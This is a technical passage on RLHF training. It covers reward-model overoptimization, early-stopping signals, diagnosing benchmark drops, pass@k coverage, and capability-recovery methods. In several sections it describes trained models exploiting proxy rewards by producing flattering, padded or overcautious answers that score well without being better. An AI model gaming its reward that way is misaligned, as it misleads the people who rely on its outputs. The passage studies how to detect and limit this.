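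Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same KL distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

The experiment's main weakness is the gold model. It can have flaws that the proxies share, and the experiment leaves out any gap between what labelers choose and what people actually want.

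### KL penalty or early stopping

A developer can limit drift with a KL penalty or by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. An unpenalized run had about the same gold score when it passed the distance at which a penalized run settled. They concluded that the penalty affects the gold score much as early stopping does.

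However, the two methods produce different models, since the penalized models had higher proxy scores at equal KL distance. One possible reason is that a penalized run takes many more steps to reach a given distance, and during some of them the model learns to give answers that the proxy overrates. Models with equal gold scores could also differ in their skill at mathematics or code, and so have different alignment taxes.

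Lambert contradicts this result, writing that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be very sensitive to the training settings. Early stopping has a practical advantage because the checkpoints of a single run cover a range of distances, while each new penalty value requires another run.

### KL distance as a budget

Many developers already log KL divergence, and Lambert notes that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. But KL is a crude stopping signal. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can drift in ways that change neither reward score, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a lot. PPO also reaches a far higher KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method can't be carried over to the other.

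A reward model trained on more comparisons should support a larger KL budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much larger. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the expected improvement is at most

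$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average, so extra comparisons help less and less. A sensible KL budget is roughly $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 nats (units of KL divergence using natural logarithms).

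Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward and one based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0 percent, too close to favor either clearly. A curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80 percent. They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, and nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. The result is a good reason not to expect more data to allow much more optimization, but it can't be used to set the number of nats at which to stop a PPO run.

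### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it shows the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the preference pairs. For each method they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

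As KL distance grew, win rates rose and then fell. When the constraint was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. IPO overoptimized less than the other two methods, and the smallest model overoptimized the most. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

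Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones had a clear relationship with the win rate. A developer using DPO therefore can't rely on these statistics to detect overoptimization, and has to generate answers and have them judged several times during the first pass. Watching answer length alone isn't enough either, because the models still overoptimized when Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length.

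### Held-out reward models and judges

In 2022, Anthropic used a method that needs no gold model. Its researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They used one for reinforcement learning and the other only to score the results. Lambert recounts that the two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

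To use this in a stopping rule, a developer generates answers to a fixed set of a few hundred prompts at each checkpoint and scores them with both reward models. Reward scores have no natural zero, so the developer first subtracts each model's average score for the SFT answers. The models' scales may also differ, and checking both models against the same labeled comparisons helps to align the scales.

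A gap between the training and held-out reward scores means that part of the gain appears only in the training score. The answers may still be improving, since ordinary noise is enough to open a gap. The sensible response is to evaluate more often once a gap appears, and to stop training when the held-out score is clearly falling.

Holding out half the data leaves less for the reward model used in training. A smaller held-out share can work if it contains far more than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed. A more serious weakness is that both reward models learn from the same raters. If the raters like long or flattering answers, both models will reward them and no gap will appear between their scores.

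It also helps to score different kinds of prompt separately, because an average could easily hide too much training on one kind and too little on another. Some of Anthropic's early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained the models too much for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness.

A language model from another developer can be a more independent judge. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tracked how often GPT-4 preferred a Llama3-8B model's answers to those of its SFT version, counting a tie as half a win. Under ordinary PPO, this win rate fell sharply late in training. With 400 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so a collapse like this one is much easier to detect than a slight decline. The judge should also see each pair in both orders, because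 the order can affect its choice.

### Detecting unusual answers

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for overoptimization inside the reward model. They train their reward model, InfoRM, to compress each answer into a short list of numbers, favoring information that helps predict human preference and penalizing any other information about the answer.

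The detector first records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these numbers over the SFT model's answers. For each new answer $s$ it then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu),$$

which measures how unusual the answer is, taking into account how much each number normally varies. If the SFT answers follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ has a known distribution, and the detector flags any answer that would be this unusual less than 1 percent of the time. The share of flagged answers is the warning signal, called MOP. It should be about 1 percent if training has changed nothing.

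In tests on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly. The flagged answers largely matched those that GPT-4 identified as overcautious, off target or padded. Miao and colleagues suggest using MOP to choose training settings and decide when to stop a run.

The MOP detector works only with InfoRM, because answers that looked unusual in an ordinary reward model's internal space were often harmless. Even with InfoRM, an unusual answer could be an unusually good one. MOP is most useful to a developer who is already willing to train this kind of reward model.

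### Stopping when the reward levels off

Ending a run when the training reward stops growing saves compute and needs no extra evaluation. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, studied this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Their rule compares the reward gained over the last $k$ steps with the total gain since the start:

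$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_{t-k}]}{\mathbb{E}[r_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_1]} \le \delta$$

If the reward has risen from 0.20 to 0.60 and the last window added 0.01, that window contributed 2.5 percent of the total gain. This is below a $\delta$ of 5 percent, so the run stops.

They report that training beyond 70 to 80 percent of one pass through the data brought negligible gains. But they also describe the reward as rising fastest between 10 and 20 percent of the pass and staying nearly flat after that, so a run could probably stop much earlier. Zhang and colleagues found in their EvalStop simulations that using a fixed stopping point is risky.

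Ghosh and colleagues say the plateau occurs because the answers to a prompt eventually earn similar rewards, which shrinks the advantages that drive the updates. But GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the shrinkage. Two answers scoring 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and 1, just as they would if they had scored 0 and 1. The advantages vanish only if every answer earns the same reward, which is common when answers are simply right or wrong. A learned reward model almost never gives exact ties, so the updates stay large and increasingly follow noise, much as Kutalev and Markoff found with PPO. A plateau is therefore a stronger reason to stop in preference training than in mathematics. But the rule can't detect overoptimization while the reward is still climbing.

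### The theory of stopping under a wrong reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a stopping rule can avoid overoptimization without measuring true quality, provided the developer knows how wrong the proxy reward could be. The theory covers systems with a finite number of states and actions. It represents a policy as a vector $\eta$ that lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is the dot product of $\eta$ and the reward vector, so a reward function can be treated as a direction, and the error in a proxy reward is the angle between it and the true reward.

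The possible values of $\eta$ form a solid with flat faces. Training moves $\eta$ in the proxy reward's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Once $\eta$ reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and moving toward more proxy reward may then lower the true reward.

Let $J_1$ be the expected proxy reward, $\theta$ the largest angle the developer thinks possible, and $\|R_1\|$ the length of the proxy reward vector, ignoring any part that no policy can affect. The rule stops at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

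$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behavior, which is at most $\|R_1\|$. Training stops when this rate falls below 50 percent of that maximum if $\theta$ is 30 degrees, or below 17 percent if $\theta$ is 10 degrees.

If the true reward is within $\theta$ of the proxy, it can't have started to fall by then. If the rate also declines steadily, no other stopping point on the path has a better worst case. Without a steady decline, the rule still prevents a fall but may stop at a poor point. If $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee doesn't hold.

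Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments and rewards. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 percent of them without the stopping rule, and in none with it. However, training with the rule lost between 10 and 44 percent of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment.

A developer can't compute $\eta$ exactly for a language model, and nobody knows $\theta$ for a real reward model. Replacing the change in $\eta$ with the change in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ would probably fail. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, so the rate would not have dropped in time to give a warning.

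### Combining the signals

Benchmarks work best as a minimum standard, with a held-out preference measure, from a second reward model or a judge, used to choose among the checkpoints that pass. The table adds invented held-out scores to the earlier run.

| Step | Training reward | Held-out reward | Rules out a benchmark drop over 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.9 | yes |
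| 300 | 1.3 | 1.1 | yes |
| 400 | 1.5 | 1.1 | yes |
| 500 | 1.6 | 1.0 | no |
| 600 | 1.7 | 0.8 | no |
| 700 | 1.7 | 0.6 | no |

The training reward is highest at steps 600 and 700, but by then the model has lost mathematical ability and its held-out score has passed its peak. The checkpoints at steps 300 and 400 tie on the held-out score and pass the benchmark test. People can then compare these two checkpoints with each other and with the SFT model, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

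Human comparison is too slow and expensive to use at every checkpoint. If people prefer one model 60 percent of the time, an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference requires about 155 comparisons, using a one-sided 5 percent test and ignoring ties. A 55 percent preference requires about 620. If raters still can't separate two checkpoints, such as steps 300 and 400, the earlier one is the safer choice because it has drifted less from the starting model. Raters should also check facts, since those who judge only by impression may reward the flattery that the comparison is meant to detect.

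If the held-out score rises while a benchmark falls, the developer faces a real trade-off between more pleasing answers and the skill the benchmark measures. If people dislike answers that both reward models score highly, more training against the same reward will probably make the answers worse. These people's comparisons can help train a new reward model for another round. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, each such round could add as much gold reward as the first, though they expect this to stop holding once the rounds become too short.

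## Telling lost ability from changed behaviour

A benchmark score can fall even though the model is as skilled as before. The model may have refused the question, hit the token limit, written its answer in a form the scoring script can't read, or skipped the working it used to rely on to get the right answer. Or it may have worked through the whole problem and got it wrong, which is the only case that suggests lost ability. A few checks can separate these causes, and they take little compute compared with another training run.

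### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The developer should start by reading the items that went from right to wrong. The earlier GSM8K example had 60 of them, which one person can read in an afternoon. Harmon and colleagues read model answers and found that some models trained on code reasoning ignored the instruction to reply with a letter. When the options were numbers, these models gave the number instead. One mathematics model sometimes produced random text in several languages. In both cases, the researchers suspected that much of the apparent forgetting was weaker instruction following.

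The next step is to count refusals and unreadable answers across the whole benchmark for both models. If unreadable answers have become more common, the developer can repair the scoring script and rescore the saved answers. More refusals mean that training has changed which questions the model will answer. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, so it is worth rewording the request and asking again.

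Answers that hit the token limit need to be rerun with a higher limit. If they then come out right, the model still has the skill but uses more tokens to apply it. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with the model it started from. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model hit the limit in 30.6 percent of its answers and DeepScaleR in 12.2 percent. At 32,000 tokens, the figures were 5.6 and 0.4 percent. The shorter limit therefore favoured the trained model, but it would put a model at a disadvantage after preference training that lengthens its answers.

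Adding a few worked examples to the prompt tests whether the checkpoint has stopped showing its working or has misread the task. The checkpoint and the model it was trained from need the same examples. If only the checkpoint improves, it still had the ability, but the plain prompt no longer brought it out. If both improve equally, the examples help both models and the gap still needs explaining.

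The check that takes the most compute is to sample many answers to each changed item from both models. An item that each model solves half the time has a one in four chance of going from right to wrong with no change in skill. If the checkpoint solves an item about as often as the SFT model does, the apparent loss was due to chance. If it solves the item less often but still sometimes, it has become less reliable. If it never solves the item, the loss may be real, although 16 failures in a row only rule out a success rate above about 17 percent. This check doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing among four options 16 times will almost certainly be right at least once.

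### Evidence that training suppresses abilities

According to Harmon and colleagues, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) finds that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit task inference rather than erasing its capabilities. A language model must infer from the text alone what kind of response is wanted. After training on thousands of requests for friendly advice, it may treat a terse arithmetic question as another such request and give a quick, chatty answer that doesn't use its arithmetic ability, which could still be intact.

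If this account is right, a prompt that makes the task obvious should bring the ability back. The code-specialized models only partly fit this prediction. Solved examples in the prompt helped them follow instructions, but Harmon and colleagues still measured low to moderate forgetting. They caution that the measured forgetting may itself reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the models still have.

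Following single questions through a training run provides another kind of evidence. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 4,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with supervised fine-tuning. They saved eight checkpoints per GRPO run and tested checkpoints from both kinds of training on five benchmarks at temperature 0. They measured "temporal forgetting" as the share of questions that some earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the final one got wrong.

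| Model and training | Benchmark | Right at the end | Right at some checkpoint | Temporal forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | MATH-500 | 79.8% | 86.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | GPQA | 25.3% | 81.4% | 56.1% |

The figures of 6.4 to 56.1 percent are shares of all questions, not of the final errors as the abstract says. Guessing probably inflates the highest figure a great deal. GPQA has four options, so a model that answered at random at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90 percent of the questions and score 65 percent on this measure. The results on OlympiadBench, which has competition problems with written answers, are much harder to explain by guessing.

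Li and colleagues saw the answers to many questions alternate between right and wrong during a run. If a model solves a problem, fails it at the next checkpoint and solves it again later, training probably never erased the ability. A small change in the weights can change the model's answer, even at temperature 0.

However, chance doesn't explain everything. Li and colleagues separately drew 64 answers to each problem, either all from the final checkpoint or evenly from all eight. Using all eight raised the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points, or about six of the 30 problems. On AIME 2025 the gain was only about 4 points. Some earlier checkpoints could evidently solve problems that the final one rarely or never solved. They expect PPO and DPO to cause similar forgetting but didn't test either.

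### What sampling many answers can reveal

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is right, can detect changes that a single sample misses. For a problem with success probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. In Yang's example, a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 0.92 probability of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the success rate to 0.01 percent, that probability falls to 0.025. An ordinary benchmark score would barely change, since the model already failed the problem nearly every time.

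Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes this kind of loss. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 held-out problems.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
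| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model nearly three times as likely to succeed on one attempt, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. A KL penalty didn't help. A small one left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

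Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose one strategy solves 60 of 100 problems, another solves the remaining 40, and the model picks between them at random. Its pass@1 is 50 percent and its pass@10 is 99.9 percent. If training makes the model use the more successful strategy 90 percent of the time, pass@1 rises to 58 percent, but pass@10 falls to 86 percent because the model now seldom tries the only strategy that works on the other 40 problems. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that solves some problems, any gain in pass@1 makes some problem less likely to be solved. The base model overtakes the trained model at large $k$ only if the hardest problems also depend on strategies that are worse than average overall. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, training can favor it without making any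 problem less likely to be solved.

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses. If so, part of the lost coverage was never real ability. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it ever got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems.

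Others report that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though the model stopped solving a growing number of others as training continued. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models. Their method also trained the models on a few solutions written by a stronger teacher, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, but raised it by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for Llama 3.1 8B.

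Yang tested whether the reported losses were statistically significant. Among nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one showed both a significant gain with few attempts and a significant loss with many, and it no longer showed both after correction for multiple tests. Yang then ran four models on 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while the two with 7 billion showed no significant loss.

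The real losses came from 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve. The trained models had settled on one wrong answer to each. Over 99 percent of the responses ended normally with an answer in the required format, so neither the token limit nor the script caused the losses. A trained model still failed most of these problems when given up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning. This is the best evidence that some losses are more than a change in style, although further training might still reverse them.

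Reinforcement learning can probably narrow the range of problems a model solves, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models and isn't inevitable. All these experiments used rewards that a program could check. Training with a learned reward model may have a similar effect, since it also makes high-scoring answers more common at the expense of others, but none of the experiments tested that.

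A benchmark score based on one sample per item measures average reliability, and it can rise while coverage falls. In Cai and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 9.2 to 12.4 percent but lowered pass@256 from 73.6 to 55.4, so a monitor tracking pass@1 would have recorded progress. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that such losses matter for agents and search systems, which try many answers and keep one that works. Developers of such systems should compare pass@k at a few planned checkpoints. Yang calculates that adding problems improves the comparison far more than adding samples per problem, so 16 answers to every HumanEval problem are more useful than 256 answers to ten of them.

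### Sorting a HumanEval drop by cause

Suppose an SFT model solves 115 of the 164 HumanEval problems and a checkpoint solves 107, a drop of 4.9 percentage points. The checkpoint has lost 14 problems and gained six. Under the exact paired test, a split at least this bad would occur by chance 5.8 percent of the time. The developer reads the 14 lost problems and runs the checks.

| What went wrong | Lost items | Result of the check |
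|---|---|---|
| Refused to write an encryption function | 1 | correct after rewording |
| Explanation mixed in with the code | 3 | correct after repairing the script |
| Answer cut off | 2 | correct with twice the token limit |
| Sketch instead of a full function | 1 | correct with two worked examples in the prompt |
| Wrong code, but solved as often as before in 16 samples | 3 | chance |
| Wrong code, solved far less often than before | 4 | lost ability |

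Seven of the 14 losses come from changed behavior. The developer also has to apply the same repairs to the SFT model, since recovering items only for the checkpoint would bias the comparison. If the repairs don't change the SFT model's score, the checkpoint's repaired score of 114 is one problem lower.

The six gains need sampling too. If three are chance and three are problems that the checkpoint now solves more often, the chance losses and gains cancel. That leaves four problems lost and three gained, a net loss of ability of one problem, or 0.6 points, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. The four lost problems are still worth examining, because if they all involve string handling, for example, the developer has a reason to test that skill on a larger set.

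### Whether a suppressed ability counts as a tax

Someone who types a question and reads one answer gets no benefit from an ability that the model doesn't use. In the example, the three script failures don't affect this user, because a person can find the code within the explanation. The refusal, the sketch and the four wrong programs do affect them, and so do the two unfinished answers if the product has the same token limit as the test. Counting the script failures as correct gives a score of 110 and a tax of 3.0 points.

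The tax is smaller for a developer who can add worked examples to a hidden prompt, raise the token limit or correct the behavior with a little more training. But recovery takes extra compute, which is how Leike defines the tax. By that definition, a model that always needs four attempts to match its old performance has a tax of 300 percent. More attempts also help only if something can pick out the right answer. Unit tests can do this for code, but there is no equally easy check for a question about history.

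The score under normal use and the score after recovery are therefore both worth reporting. The stopping decision should depend mainly on the drop that remains after the checks. If a faulty script or a short token limit caused the drop, ending the run gives up reward without preserving any ability. A good reason to stop is a growing number of problems that the model can no longer solve even in many attempts.

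## Recovering capability without giving up the training

Stopping a run when a skill starts to disappear also gives up any preference gain the remaining steps would have brought. A developer who wants to keep both the skill and the gain can change what the model trains on, restrict how its weights move, or blend the trained model with an earlier one. All of these methods use extra compute or give up some of the preference gain.

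### Mixing pretraining text into PPO

OpenAI dealt with InstructGPT's benchmark losses by continuing to train the model on ordinary text during PPO. Ouyang and colleagues call this PPO-ptx. It adds a term to the PPO objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

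The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, as before. The second is the average log probability the model assigns to passages $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. An update that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text lowers this term, even if none of the training prompts resemble that text.

The team used $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$, with eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote, or about two million in all. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests commonsense sentence completion.

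| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining term recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation. It recovered much less on DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.53, PPO 13.08 and PPO-ptx 15.23. OpenAI's SFT model scored only 15.79 on that test, so most of the loss probably occurred during supervised fine-tuning, too early for a term added during PPO to prevent it.

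Raising the KL coefficient would be simpler, and Ouyang and colleagues tried that on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They removed the pretraining term, measured KL divergence from GPT-3 itself and raised $\beta$ as high as 2.0, which is 100 times the usual value. The reward on held-out prompts fell substantially, yet the DROP and SQuADv2 scores never fully recovered. With the pretraining term, any $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored both scores on the same model, and reward fell only slightly. The pretraining term probably works better because it covers a much wider range of text than the KL penalty, which covers only the training prompts.

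Labelers liked PPO-ptx answers about as much as plain PPO answers, but PPO-ptx doubled the training time. With four passages of pretraining text per answer, the model often got worse at predicting such text during the run. Using 32 gave better human ratings in early experiments but took several times as long.

Training on internet text may also bring back some of that text's faults. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model answered 54.6 percent truthfully. The PPO-ptx version answered 29.7 percent truthfully, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2 percent. At 175 billion parameters the gap was much smaller, with PPO at 75.5 percent and PPO-ptx at 71.2 percent.

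PPO-ptx doesn't remove the need to monitor benchmarks. Over a training run twice as long, the small model's DROP and SQuADv2 scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below. Developers who start from a downloaded model also rarely have its pretraining data, so they would have to substitute other general text.

### Averaging the weights

Model averaging needs no further training. It takes each weight in the model before preference training and the same weight afterwards, and sets the new weight somewhere between them:

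$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{post}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the trained model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the earlier one. A developer can try several values in an afternoon, since each requires only a new evaluation.

Averaging helps if, on the path from the original model to the trained one, most of the preference gain comes early and most of the damage comes late. Suppose that at a fraction $t$ of the way to the trained model, the gain is $1-(1-t)^2$ of its final size and the damage is $t^2$ of its final size. The halfway model then has 75 percent of the gain and 25 percent of the damage. If both grew in proportion to $t$, it would have half of each, and averaging would only undo part of the training.

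The evidence on averaging is mixed. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024), cited by Harmon and colleagues, found that averaging reduces the forgetting caused by RLHF. Lin and colleagues also let $\alpha$ differ between layers, which could help if the preference gain and the damage are in different parts of the network.

Harmon and colleagues got less encouraging results when they blended three trained models of 7 billion parameters with the models they came from. Even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. The original OpenThinker improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate number of items. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their models' weights had moved further than is usual in merging research, and that blending two models may work less well than blending eight or more. None of the three had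 been through preference training. Qwen2.5-Coder was further pretrained on a large amount of code, and the OpenThinker models were trained on reasoning. A short RLHF run moves the weights less, so blending may well work better after RLHF.

Thede and colleagues tested a related method, TIES merging, which drops small weight changes before combining models. They applied it to models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of legal and general data. Giving the fine-tuned model more influence in the merge improved performance on legal tasks but increased forgetting on other tasks, and no setting avoided this trade-off.

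### Limiting the update with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 leaves about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. This saves a lot of memory, and many developers expect it to limit forgetting too.

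In Thede and colleagues' experiments, LoRA had the same trade-off as merging. Higher ranks improved legal performance but increased forgetting. A low rank restricts the form of the update, but the model's behavior can still change a lot. A developer who uses LoRA to save memory should therefore monitor benchmarks as closely as with full training.

### Choosing which preference pairs to use

Some preference pairs do more damage than others. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, propose a method called BALIGN, which scores every pair before DPO and discards the risky ones. Three properties make a pair risky:

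- The starting model already finds one answer much more likely than the other, per token. If it favors the preferred answer, there is little left to learn, and if it favors the rejected one, learning the preference takes a large change.
- The two answers differ a lot in length, so the model may learn about length rather than quality.
- The prompt and preferred answer share a lot of distinctive vocabulary with general capability data. The method measures this with TF-IDF, a standard weighting that counts rare words more heavily than common ones.

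BALIGN rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three with a weight on the third, and keeps the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest totals. It requires at most one pass of the starting model over the data. Kutalev and Markoff used a simpler filter of this kind for their second DPO dataset, keeping pairs whose answers were likely under the SFT model.

To check the scores separately, Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into five equal groups by each score and trained a model on each group. From the least to the most risky group, the average benchmark loss rose from 0.08 to 3.48 points for the likelihood score and from 0.38 to 2.19 points for length. For the vocabulary score, the loss was about the same in the lowest and highest groups (0.95 and 0.85 points), although Kim and colleagues argue that shared vocabulary makes updates interfere with existing skills. The alignment gain fell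 from 3.80 to 1.67 points between those two groups.

The main experiment used Anthropic's public preference data, with about 43,000 pairs each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The capability measure is the average score on MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The alignment measure is the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigns the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Each cell gives the capability loss, then the alignment gain, in points.

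| Model and preference data | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Much of the benefit came from training less. Training on a random 5 percent of the pairs achieved between 58 and 97 percent of BALIGN's reduction in capability loss. With the paper's settings, that means about 50 updates instead of about 1,000, which is close to stopping very early. On Llama's harmlessness data, the difference between random and selected pairs (1.08 against 0.93 points) is far too small to distinguish from noise, since HumanEval's sampling error alone adds about 0.7 points to the error of a five-test average.

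BALIGN also kept the alignment gain, which is its more convincing advantage. On harmlessness, the selected pairs produced gains 3.8 and 4.9 points larger than the random pairs did, and each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. But this measure doesn't use answers the trained model wrote, so a developer still needs a judge or people to confirm the gain, as with Rafailov and colleagues' models.

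Broadening the training data is less reliable than choosing better pairs. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal training mixture with an equal amount of general data from Tülu 3, forgetting decreased for some abilities but increased slightly for mathematics and reasoning.

### Removing the part of an update that does damage

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, change the update itself. They call their method orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), and it works as follows:

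1. Collect 100 to 200 examples of each ability to protect. The team used one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each set. Moving the weights along this gradient increases the loss fastest.
3. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, $u_1, \dots, u_m$, by subtracting from each gradient its overlap with the earlier ones.
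4. At each training step, compute the ordinary gradient $g$ of the safety loss and subtract its overlap with every protected direction:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \langle g, u_j\rangle\, u_j$$

5. Update the weights with $\tilde g$ instead of $g$.
6. Recompute the protected directions regularly, every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for supervised fine-tuning.

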